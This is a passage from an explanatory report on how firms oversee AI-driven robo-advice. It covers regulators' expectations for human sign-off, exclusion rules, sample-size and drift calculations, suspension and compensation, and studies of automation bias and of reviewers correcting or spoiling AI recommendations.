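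The SFC generally considers it high-risk to use a language model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research. It expects a human in the loop to check such output for factual accuracy before the firm relays it to the user, according to Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024). The aim is to catch hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

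"Factual accuracy" is narrower than suitability. The invented client's report could name the right funds, quote the right charges and describe past returns correctly, and still recommend 80% in shares. A reviewer who checked only the facts would pass it. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) explains that the SFC calls such uses high-risk partly because bad output may lead firms to recommend unsuitable products, so the SFC is very unlikely to want that report approved. A sensible firm would have the reviewer check both accuracy and suitability.

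Besides human review, the SFC requires the firm to validate the model and test whether its answers change when someone rewords a question without changing the meaning. The firm must also tell clients, every time they use the model, that they are dealing with AI and that the output may be inaccurate. Debevoise adds that testing and monitoring must continue even where a person reviews the output. A reviewer who sees one answer per client would not discover, for example, that the model recommends cash when the client writes "house deposit" and shares when she writes "money for a flat", because that requires putting both questions to the model.

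How much flexibility a firm has over human review is less clear. Firms can apply the whole circular in proportion to the risk of each use. Clifford Chance report that the SFC may also be flexible about human review, depending on the use, and A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* describes this as a case-by-case matter. A&O Shearman give the surveillance of communications as an example of a task where review might be impractical. Recommending investments to clients is a very different task, so a firm whose chatbot recommends funds within seconds should not assume that the SFC would waive human review. The safer design is to limit the chatbot to general explanations and hold anything that amounts to a recommendation for review.

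Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that the circular was still in force in June 2026, when the SFC reminded firms of the circular's principles and of their duty to notify the regulator about high-risk uses. The next change will probably concern agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. At Hong Kong FinTech Week 2026, the SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, called human review of every intermediate step unrealistic and promised practical guidance that would preserve human accountability throughout the process. The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026) also reports that, of 20 large financial firms the SFC surveyed, 30% already used agentic AI and 25% were piloting it.

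Leung's remarks, as reported, leave in place the review of advice before it reaches the client, but they show how little a final check may reveal. An agent might read a client's bank data, estimate her spending, work out her goals, compare funds and write a report. At 2,000 clients a day, those five steps would produce 10,000 outputs, more than anyone could read. If the agent mistook a client's house deposit for retirement savings at the third step, the fund comparison and the report would both fit a retirement plan. The reviewer would find a well-argued report and would catch the error only by going back to what the client wrote.

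### How does sign-off weaken in practice?

Marks & Clerk's *Humans in the loop won't fix AI hallucinations* describes human review of every AI output as sensible in principle but often inadequate in practice. In robo-advice, bulk approval is one obvious way review can become inadequate. Suppose a firm groups recommendations by profile and adds a "select all" button. A reviewer gets a batch of 200 growth portfolios, four of them unsuitable, opens five files and approves the whole batch. There is only about a 10% chance that she opened any of the four, but the log shows 200 approvals under her name.

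A firm can look for this in its own records. If a proportion $q$ of recommendations is unsuitable and the errors occur independently, the chance that a run of $n$ files contains none is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 2%, a run of 200 files has about a 1.8% chance of containing nothing to correct. A reviewer who approves 200 in a row without changes has therefore either had an unusually clean run or missed something. The test is rough, because errors often cluster and the firm may not know $q$, but it takes almost no effort. Very short reading times would also suggest that the reviewer is missing errors.

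A firm can start releasing advice automatically without anyone deciding to abandon sign-off. When the queue grows, a manager might let files without warning flags, such as the invented client's, skip review. An approval can also become outdated when a client's circumstances change. Suppose a client says she is saving for retirement, and a reviewer approves 80% in shares. A year later, she changes her goal to buying a house in two years. If the software keeps the portfolio because its status is still "approved", the firm is giving her advice that nobody has reviewed for her new goal. The Canadian rule on reviewing every change to a client's information is meant for cases like this.

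The term "human-in-the-loop" can also cover weaker checks than sign-off on each output. When Hong Kong's privacy commissioner checked 60 organisations in January 2026, in sectors from banking to beauty services, nearly 80% of those that processed personal data with AI had a "human-in-the-loop" approach, according to Human Resources Online (2026). That figure doesn't show whether someone reads each output or is only available to take calls. The CSA also use the term loosely in their general guidance, to mean that people can effectively monitor a system's input or output, as appropriate, before its use. A firm could arguably meet that description by checking questionnaires and never looking at portfolios, although the stricter duties of a Canadian representative would still apply.

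Marketing departments have an incentive to use "human in the loop" in its loosest sense. A client who reads the phrase on a website may well believe that an adviser has approved her portfolio, when the firm only offers a helpline. The CSA warn against "AI washing", which covers false or embellished claims about a firm's use of AI. Exaggerating human involvement is similarly misleading, and a Canadian firm that did so would probably breach its duty to deal fairly and honestly with clients.

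A more honest claim would be "a qualified adviser reads your answers and approves your portfolio before you see it". The firm could check this by counting the recommendations in its log that went out before an approval, or after an approval that took only three seconds.

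## How does supervision at design and monitoring work?

A firm that relies on supervision lets advice reach clients without a reviewer's approval. Its staff decide beforehand what the software may recommend, and check afterwards what it did recommend. Otioma and MacNeil point out that even a fully automated service involves people in its design, such as lawyers who help build regulatory duties into the software and keep reviewing its risks after launch.

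*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many results together and then redesigns or retrains the system. Supervision of robo-advice is mostly systemic, so the hypothetical client's best protection is a limit that someone set before she filled in the form.

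### Choosing products and scoring answers

The firm first decides which products the software may recommend. If the list contains only five portfolios that hold 40% to 100% in shares, no scoring method can find a suitable one for a client saving for a house deposit. Adding a cash fund solves that problem. The software can also check every recommendation against the list. This matters most with a language model, which might name a fund that the firm has never assessed or that doesn't exist.

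ESMA expects firms to consider each product's risks, and warns them not to let a good score on another risk offset poor liquidity (difficulty selling quickly at a fair price). The firm has to compare liquidity directly with how long the client is willing to hold the investment. Much the same reasoning applies to a client's answers. High scores for age and comfort with risk offset the invented client's two-year horizon.

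The firm could use the lowest score instead of the average. Her scores of 5, 5, 4 and 1 would then give her a 1, and she would get cash. But a freelancer with an unsteady income who was saving for retirement might also score 1 on one question, and cash would be a poor choice for the next 30 years. A better design treats some answers as limits and others as preferences. The client's time horizon and capacity for loss set the maximum proportion of shares she may hold, and her comfort with risk determines her allocation within that limit.

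ESMA considers a tool unfit for purpose if it classifies clients too broadly. It also thinks a firm advising a couple would probably break the rules by averaging their knowledge of investments. The prudent course is to assess the couple by the partner who knows less.

### Writing the exclusion rule

The 20% cap on shares for money needed within three years would have stopped the invented client's recommendation. With $h$ as the number of months until the client needs the money and $w$ as the fraction of the portfolio in shares, the rule is:

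$$\text{if } h < 36 \text{ and } w > 0.20, \text{ do not release the recommendation.}$$

For her, $h$ is 24 and $w$ is 0.80, so the software blocks the advice. It could then offer the cash fund, ask about other savings or pass her to an adviser. If it cut the shares to 20%, she would have £6,000 in shares, and a 30% fall would cost her £1,800 instead of £7,200. That may still be too much for someone with a fixed date and no other savings, so the firm could add a rule that allows such clients no shares.

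The rule should run on the finished recommendation rather than inside the scoring formula, so that it works whether a formula, a machine-learning model or a language model chose the portfolio. The firm should also restrict a language model to choosing from a numbered list of portfolios and have ordinary software fill in the percentages, because the rule cannot check a description such as "mostly global shares", which contains no number.

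Missing answers need a separate rule. In many programming languages, a test of whether a missing number is less than 36 returns "no", so a client who left the date blank would pass. The 36-month boundary is also abrupt, since a client who needs the money in 35 months may hold up to 20% in shares and one who needs it in 37 months may hold up to 80%. The ceiling could instead rise by 15 percentage points a year, from 20% at three years to 80% at seven.

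Clients can also get around the rule. The hypothetical client might see the cash recommendation, change her date to ten years away minutes later, and receive the portfolio she wanted. ESMA suggests that firms look for profiles that clients change often or shortly before investing, and refer them to a control function such as compliance.

Some clients should leave the process without any automated advice. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sets out its expectations for such cases in Regulatory Guide 255, *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016). If a client's answers are inconsistent, the firm can explain the problem and let her change them, contact her, or filter her out. ASIC is also more likely to scrutinise a service that advises everyone who applies. A firm can easily count the applicants its rules turn away, and if there are none,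 the rules are probably too weak.

The Central Bank of Bahrain's *DA-2 Algorithm Governance* (2019) requires controls that suspend advice when answers to the risk-profiling questions conflict. Those controls might not help the invented client, whose answers about risk don't conflict.

### Testing on sample clients

Before launch, staff test the software on made-up clients. Before anyone sees the software's answers, an experienced adviser should write down an acceptable range for how much of each client's portfolio is in shares. The test set might include the invented client and several variations of her: one who needs the money in 37 months, one who gives no date, one with £100,000 elsewhere and one who is saving for retirement.

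A rule-based service with five questions and five possible answers to each has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations of answers, and a computer can run them all. Advisers won't write an expected recommendation for every combination, but staff can test general properties instead. For example, shortening a client's investment horizon without changing any other answer should never increase her allocation to shares. This kind of test also suits a machine-learning model, which has no written branches to check one by one.

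Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) 2018 guidelines on digital advice, firms should test hypothetical inputs to check that the resulting risk profiles match the firm's own method, according to WealthBriefingAsia. This test can find coding errors but not flaws in the method itself. The invented client's case would pass because the software applies the firm's averaging method correctly. It would fail only if the tester compared the portfolio with an adviser's view of what suits her.

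### Approving changes

After launch, the firm has to control who can alter the software. ASIC expects it to have security arrangements to prevent unauthorised access and records of every change made in the past seven years. ASIC and ESMA both want an "internal sign-off process" to confirm that the firm has carried out its documentation, testing and monitoring. The term does not refer to a reviewer approving a single recommendation.

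The person approving a change can see whose advice it would alter by running the old and new versions on past clients. Suppose the firm wants to lower the threshold for the 80% portfolio from 3.5 to 3.4. It runs both versions on last month's 40,000 clients and finds that 1,200 of them would move into that portfolio. The approver should read 50 files from those 1,200, because 50 files picked from the full 40,000 would include only one or two clients whose advice had changed.

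Changes to wording need the same care. If a designer replaces "When will you need this money?" with "How long do you plan to invest?", clients may answer differently, and the firm can't tell how from old data. If the system uses a language model, editing its instructions changes the advice, and so does a vendor update, even if the firm itself changes nothing.

ASIC expects the firm to have at least one person who understands the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, though not necessarily its code, and at least one who can review the quality of the advice. One employee may do both. The expectation still applies if an outside company built the software. A firm can meet it fairly easily if the algorithm follows written rules, but less easily if it uses a machine-learning model, whose individual scores are difficult to explain.

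### Live alerts

Once the service is running, the system overseer needs to know quickly if something breaks. Some alerts respond to a single event, such as a missing price feed or a recommendation for a fund that is not on the approved list. Others respond to an unusual total.

Suppose 30% of the firm's clients normally get the portfolio with 80% in shares. At 250 recommendations an hour, chance alone will move the hourly figure, with a standard deviation of

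$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{250}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points. An alert set at three standard deviations would sound below about 21% or above about 39%. If a software update suddenly put half the clients into that portfolio, the overseer would know within an hour or so.

The same alert would miss the fault that affects the invented client. That fault affects 2% of recommendations, too few to stand out, and it has been there since launch, so it is already part of the normal 30%. A tighter threshold would produce more false alarms. Even at three standard deviations, one measure gives a false alarm about once in 370 hours, and a screen with 20 independent measures would give one every two or three working days. After repeated false alarms, an overseer may be slower to check the next alert.

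### How many cases should staff sample?

A firm finds smaller faults only if somebody reads the advice it has delivered. ASIC expects a suitably qualified person to review a sample for compliance with the law, using judgement rather than just following a checklist. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires sample testing after transactions. Neither ASIC nor ESMA sets a sample size, so the firm has to work one out.

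The calculation used earlier for a reviewer's run of approvals also gives the chance that a random sample of $n$ recommendations includes at least one case of a fault with frequency $p$:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The firm needs to review 299 cases for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of recommendations, or 2,995 cases if the fault affects 0.1%. The table shows the results for the invented firm if it samples 100 of its 2,000 daily recommendations.

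| Fault frequency | Faulty cases that checkers recognise | Sample for a 95% chance | Working days | Clients affected by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 | 3 | About 60 |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 | 30 | About 60 |
| 1% | Half | 598 | 6 | About 120 |
| 0.1% | Half | 5,990 | 60 | About 120 |

A fault ten times rarer takes ten times as long to find but affects about the same number of clients before it is found. Each affected client has a 5% chance (100 in 2,000) of being sampled, so the chance of missing 59 of them in a row is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The firm can therefore be 95% sure of having sampled at least one only after about 59 clients have been affected, however long that takes. On average, the first affected client to be sampled is about the 20th.

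To protect more clients, the firm therefore has to read a larger share of the advice or get better at recognising faults. Extra sampling helps most right after a change, when a new fault is most likely, and ASIC expects closer scrutiny then. If the firm read 400 recommendations a day for the first few days, it would have a 95% chance of sampling a new fault by the time about 14 clients were affected.

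The fault affecting the invented client occurs in 2% of cases, so the first day's sample has an 87% chance of including at least one, though the checker may not recognise it.

A targeted sample would need far fewer files. Suppose 60 of the day's 2,000 clients need their money within three years, and 40 of those 60 get too many shares. A checker who read ten of the 60 files would almost certainly come across the fault. However, somebody has to suspect a problem with short horizons before choosing that group, so the firm still needs a random sample to find faults nobody has thought of.

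A sample with no errors also doesn't rule out a fault. If the firm reads 500 cases in a week and finds nothing wrong, a fault could still plausibly affect 0.6% of recommendations, or 12 clients a day. The same limit applies to tests of language models, where 20 correct answers to the same question are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

### Complaints and outcomes

Clients' complaints cost the firm nothing to collect, but they arrive late and depend on the market. Under the market assumptions used earlier, the hypothetical client has about a six in ten chance of ending her two years with more money than if she had held cash. She would then have no reason to complain, and neither would most people in her position. If the firm made 40 unsuitable recommendations a day and waited two years for the first complaint, about 20,000 clients would have received unsuitable recommendations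 by then.

Good returns don't show that the advice was suitable, so the overseer should look for outcomes that contradict what clients said. If many people who said they would invest for ten years withdraw everything within two, the question about how long they plan to invest is probably failing. Large withdrawals for house purchases would also suggest this. The overseer should also look for clients who said they were comfortable with risk but sell after a small fall.

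This work depends on good records. ESMA wants firms to design their records so that staff can detect mis-selling and find out later why the firm gave a piece of advice, even if the client didn't act on it.

### How does a firm measure drift?

Drift is a change over time in clients, markets or model behaviour that makes earlier tests unreliable. It can make a rule-based service worse even if its code stays the same.

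Suppose that when the firm tested its software, 3% of clients needed their money within three years, 37% within three to ten years and 60% later. It then advertises to first-time buyers, and the figures become 12%, 37% and 51%. A common measure of such a shift, used widely in credit scoring, is the population stability index:

$$\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

where $b_i$ is the share of clients in group $i$ at the time of testing and $a_i$ is the share now. Here it comes to 0.14. By a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so the firm should take a closer look. It would find that clients with short horizons had risen from 60 a day to 240. If two-thirds of them still got too many shares, unsuitable recommendations would have risen from 40 a day to 160, under exactly the same rules.

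The index shows that the clients have changed, but not whether the advice has become worse. It also depends on measuring the right characteristic. If the firm had tracked only age, 34-year-olds saving for houses would have looked much like 34-year-olds saving for retirement.

Markets can also drift away from the software's assumptions. With a risk aversion of 2, the formula in the first part gave an allocation of 78% to shares at a volatility of 16%, but at 24% it would give 35%. One bad week doesn't justify rewriting a long-term plan, but an overseer needs to decide when the old volatility estimate is no longer reasonable. ASIC expects firms to review their algorithms when markets or the law change.

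For a language model, the firm can ask it the same questions every night and compare its answers with approved ones. If a vendor's update makes the model describe a portfolio with 80% in shares as "balanced", the overseer could find out the next morning instead of hearing about it from a client. For a machine-learning model, the firm can compare its predictions with what clients later did.

### Stopping the service and restoring an earlier version

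When sampling turns up a faulty case, the overseer first has to find out whether other clients are affected. At the hypothetical firm, she could search the records for every client who needs money within three years and holds more than 20% in shares. If the search returns hundreds of names, she should stop the advice.

Gaube and colleagues emphasise that an overseer must understand enough to see when she should act and have enough control to do so. The firm should therefore name someone who can stop the service on her own, and a deputy for when she is away.

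If the fault affects only short horizons, and she is confident that it goes no further, the firm can suspend advice to those clients and continue advising the rest. She also has to deal with advice that clients have received but not yet accepted, because if the "accept" button still works, people will go on buying unsuitable portfolios after the suspension. Rebalancing needs a separate decision, because it would keep restoring the invented client's shares to 80%, but switching it off for everyone would let sound portfolios drift from their targets.

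Restoring an earlier version is the quickest repair when a recent change caused the problem. ASIC suggests storing versions electronically, and the firm should keep the product list, market assumptions and any language-model instructions with each one, since old code running on new data may not reproduce the old advice. If the firm uses a vendor's language model, it can restore its own instructions, but the vendor may have withdrawn the earlier model. Restoring an earlier version would not help the invented client, because every version has averaged the scores. The firm has to write a new rule and test it before resuming.

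### Finding and compensating clients

ASIC warns that suspending an algorithm is unlikely to be enough. Firms should have procedures to identify and contact clients who received inappropriate advice, and ASIC expects firms to compensate those who lost money. If the fault is a reportable breach, the firm must notify ASIC within 30 calendar days of first knowing that it has reasonable grounds to think so.

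In a rule-based service, staff can run the corrected rules on every stored set of answers and list the clients whose recommendations change. A language model's advice is harder to trace, because running the model again may produce different text. The firm has to search the advice it sent, which is possible only if it kept copies.

If shares have fallen by 30%, the invented client has £22,800. With suitable advice she would still have £30,000 plus interest, so on that comparison the firm owes her at least £7,200. For 60 such clients, that comes to £432,000. ASIC advises firms to check whether their insurance treats losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim. A policy that paid up to £250,000 per claim would cover the full amount if the insurer treated each client's loss as a separate claim, but would leave the firm £182,000 short if it treated them as one.

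If shares had risen instead, she would have lost nothing, but the firm should still contact her because her deposit would be in the wrong place until she moved it.

### What do regulators ask for?

Much of ESMA's list of controls matches ASIC's almost word for word. Both regulators call for documents that set out the algorithm's purpose, scope and design, a written test strategy, control over changes, and enough people to review the advice promptly. ASIC goes further on monitoring by specifying that a qualified person should review a sample of the advice. Unlike ASIC's list, ESMA's also covers software that assesses suitability in the background while a human adviser talks to the client.

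ESMA and ASIC give slightly different thresholds for when a firm should suspend advice. ESMA's is an error likely to produce unsuitable advice or break the law, while ASIC's is an error likely to cause a client loss or break Australian company law. The recommendation to the invented client would meet ESMA's threshold even in a rising market. It would probably meet ASIC's too, since advisers have a legal duty to give appropriate advice.

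Singapore's final guidelines call for frameworks to govern and supervise algorithms, according to the MAS statement in Finextra's *Singapore eases rules for robo advisors*. WealthBriefingAsia reports that the board and senior managers are "ultimately responsible" for anything that goes wrong, and that the firm should employ people with the expertise to develop and review the algorithms' method. OpenGov Asia reports that MAS proposed in its earlier consultation that firms be able to suspend advice when they detect an error or a bias. Including bias is useful because software can treat groups unfairly even when it works exactly as designed.

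In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the investment advisers it registers to have written compliance policies and to review them at least once a year. In *Robo-Advisers* (2017), its staff suggested that these policies cover testing the code before and after launch and overseeing any outside developer. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, listed good practices in its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* (2016). They include checking that a tool's method suits its task, testing its output regularly and naming the people who supervise it.

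| Regulator | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ESMA | Suitability guidelines | In application since October 2023; regulators and firms must make every effort to comply |
| ASIC | Regulatory Guide 255 | Issued in 2016, with small updates in 2021 and 2022; explains existing law |
| MAS | Digital-advice guidelines | Issued in October 2018 |
| MAS | AI risk management guidelines | Proposed in November 2025; still a proposal in February 2026 |
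| SEC staff | *Robo-Advisers* | Published in 2017; staff guidance, not a rule |
| FINRA | *Report on Digital Investment Advice* | Published in 2016; creates no new duties |

National regulators have to tell ESMA whether they comply with its guidelines and, if not, why, but firms don't have to report whether they comply. In its guide, which it still listed in September 2026, ASIC uses "must" for legal duties and "should" and "expect" for what it regards as the normal way to meet them. Firms must therefore report a breach within 30 days, but could in principle replace sampling with another method that meets the same duty. ASIC warns that departing from its expectations makes further inquiries more likely.

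ESMA and ASIC both mention decision trees as documents that a firm might keep, which suits rule-based services better than language models. Singapore's newer proposals deal with AI directly. MAS published them for consultation on 13 November 2025, and they cover oversight and risk management across financial institutions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* adds that they include controls over an AI system's whole life, including human oversight, testing and arrangements with outside suppliers. A robo-adviser that licenses its language model would need those arrangements to require the vendor to give notice of planned updates. Otherwise, it would first learn of a change through its nightly test questions.

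## Do human reviewers improve the advice, and do clients follow it?

A human reviewer improves robo-advice only if she corrects more recommendations than she makes worse. Experiments in banking and medicine show that people often fail to correct a machine's mistakes. In a study at a German bank, customers followed identical advice more often when they knew that a banker was involved.

### When does review reduce errors?

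The result depends on three rates. The software's error rate, $e$, is the share of its recommendations that are unsuitable. The reviewer's catch rate, $c$, is the share of those that she puts right. Her wrong-override rate, $b$, is the share of suitable recommendations that she changes into unsuitable ones. After review, the share of clients who get unsuitable advice is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)b$$

where the first term covers the errors she misses and the second the errors she adds.

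At the invented firm, $e$ is 2%. Suppose its reviewers catch half of the unsuitable recommendations and spoil 1% of the suitable ones. Of the day's 2,000 recommendations, they correct 20 and spoil about 20 others, so the error rate only falls to 1.98%. If they spoil only 0.1% of the suitable ones, they add about two errors, and the error rate falls to about 1.1%.

Review therefore reduces errors only if

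$$\frac{c}{b} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

With an error rate of 2%, the right-hand side is 49, because the reviewer sees 49 suitable recommendations for every unsuitable one. The table shows how often a reviewer who catches half of all errors can be wrong before review stops improving the advice.

| Software's error rate | Wrong-override rate at which review stops helping |
|---|---|
| 27% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
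| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% |

As the software becomes more accurate, a reviewer must make fewer mistakes to reduce errors overall. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but makes 0.5% of suitable recommendations unsuitable would cut the firm's error rate from 2% to about 1.5%. If the firm then fixed its scoring rule and the software's error rate fell to 0.2%, the same reviewer would raise the firm's error rate to 0.6%.

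The formula counts every error equally, although some cost clients far more than others. Putting a house deposit into shares could cost the invented client £7,200, while giving a retirement saver slightly too few shares may cost little. If the errors a reviewer catches would have done, on average, four times as much damage as the errors she adds, her catch rate needs to be only about 12 times her wrong-override rate, rather than 49 times.

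A firm can estimate $b$ with fairly little work by having a second adviser read every recommendation that a reviewer changed, since there may be only a few dozen a day. Estimating $c$ is harder because the missed errors are scattered among nearly 2,000 approvals. The firm could plant files with known errors in the queue, but this can make detection look better than it is, according to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves.

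### Did bankers improve an AI's advice?

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank that was exploring a new investment for its customers, personal loans to other people. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. It used seven facts about each loan, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income, and its predictions were correct for 73% of the loans in a separate test set. The AI recommended a loan if its expected payoff was higher than that of not investing, and it rated the loan's risk on a seven-level scale.

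In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans drawn at random from a set of 24. They had the same seven facts as the AI. For each loan, they gave a risk rating and a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and then gave their final rating and recommendation. They never saw whether the AI recommended the loan. The researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random, one made before seeing the AI's rating and one made after, and paid €10 for each correct one.

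The bankers moved towards the AI's advice, and their final recommendations matched it in 70% of cases. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

With 27 bankers, that result implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly eight points worse than the AI to two points better. The bankers' advice could therefore have been noticeably worse than the AI's without the study detecting it. A large improvement is less plausible.

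The bankers were only three percentage points less accurate than the AI, but they disagreed with it in 30% of assessments. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so one of them was right in every disagreement. The bankers therefore corrected the AI in about 13.5% of assessments and wrongly overruled it in about 16.5%. If the AI was wrong about 27% of these loans, as it was in testing, the bankers caught 50% of its errors and overruled about 23% of its correct recommendations. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers chose the 24 loans to balance risk and outcomes, and the AI's error rate on them may have been different. But it suggests that bankers caught many errors and lost the benefit by overruling correct recommendations.

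The experiment differs from sign-off of robo-advice in three ways. A loan either defaults or it doesn't, whereas a portfolio's suitability depends on the client. The bankers were advising a "typical" customer, so they could not have found a mismatch like the one between the invented client's portfolio and her purchase date. They also had no information that the AI lacked, while a robo-advice reviewer can phone the client and ask about other savings.

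Other conditions probably helped the bankers. They had to form their own opinion first and never saw the AI's recommendation, so they could not simply approve it, as reviewers can in ordinary sign-off.

### Why do reviewers accept bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to follow bad advice, for example by approving a portfolio with 80% in shares for a house deposit, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no warning. Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit computer code.

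*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion, and applies those rates to the invented firm.

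| Radiologists' experience | Correct despite a wrong suggestion | Equivalent number of the firm's 40 daily errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 8 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 10 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 18 |

When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups of radiologists rated around 80% of mammograms correctly. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. An investment reviewer might do better or worse. The AI was simulated, and the researchers had deliberately encouraged the radiologists to trust it.

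Incorrect AI advice can make people's judgements less accurate than no advice would. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy below its baseline. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in two experiments, where incorrect support from a supposed AI affected people's judgements of defendants in simulated criminal cases.

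Hiding the fact that a machine wrote the draft may not help reviewers catch its errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced participants' accuracy whatever the label. A reviewer might therefore be just as reluctant to contradict a colleague's draft as the software's.

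People also defer more to answers that are hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Automation bias in robo-advice is therefore likely to be worse for a language model's claims about a fund's record than for a portfolio the reviewer can compare with the client's answers in seconds.

Results from real work don't always match these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which specialists received a language model's assessment of some patients before seeing them. The researchers could not reliably distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without this help. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

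Some reviewers instead trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups were more likely to reject an AI's correct advice than to accept its incorrect advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it did not measure how often people overlook problems the AI hasn't flagged.

Reviewers who distrust the software can do harm when most of its advice is sound. If the hypothetical firm's reviewers wrongly changed 2% of its 1,960 suitable recommendations each day, they would add 39 unsuitable ones, almost as many as the software produces.

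### Is the reviewer better than the software?

A reviewer's value also depends on how well she would do the task alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better ($g$ = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

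The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone ($g$ = −0.54). One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns across tasks with the same interface and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
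| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to the newest studies, from 2022 and 2023.

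In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later found the same general pattern for generative AI across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g$ = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excluded rule-based decision aids, so it offers little evidence about a service built entirely on a questionnaire and a formula.

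Investment advice includes some tasks that suit a human reviewer and others that suit software. A reviewer may well be better at finding out that a client's lease ends in two years, while the software is probably better at calculating a portfolio's volatility and applying a rule consistently. It would make sense to encourage the reviewer to ask about the client's circumstances and discourage her from using her own judgment to adjust the fund weights.

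The evidence for dividing work this way is promising but weak. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments assigned separate parts in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the 2026 finding as exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

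### What if the reviewer has biases of her own?

Human advisers make systematic mistakes even without software. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied a large sample of Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers traded often, chased past returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. They typically invested their own money the same way, and their net returns of −3% a year were similar to their clients'.

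Conflicts of interest are therefore only part of the problem. A reviewer might replace a portfolio that costs 0.6% a year with an active one that costs 1.6%, and believe she has improved it. For a client with £30,000, the change adds £300 a year in charges. Banning commissions would not stop her, because she would choose the same portfolio for herself.

Advisers also differ from each other. Bianchi and Brière describe a study of around 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients at four Canadian institutions. The clients' risk tolerance, age, income, wealth, occupation and financial knowledge together explained only 12% of the variation in how much risk they took. When the researchers also accounted for each client's adviser, the figure rose to 30%. Two reviewers could therefore amend the same file quite differently, and the client would not know that her portfolio depended on which of them reviewed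 it.

Bianchi and Brière also cite an experiment in which Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people, posing as clients with different strategies and biases, to financial advisers. The advisers at first supported what the clients wanted, but their final recommendations were unrelated to those wishes. They favoured active management, failed to correct the clients' biases and even left them worse off.

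These advisers were giving their own advice, not checking a machine's, so we can't estimate $b$ from these studies. The findings do suggest which amendments to examine. A firm could require a second opinion whenever a reviewer raises a portfolio's cost or risk. Moves of retirement money into cash also need some checking.

### What helps reviewers catch more errors?

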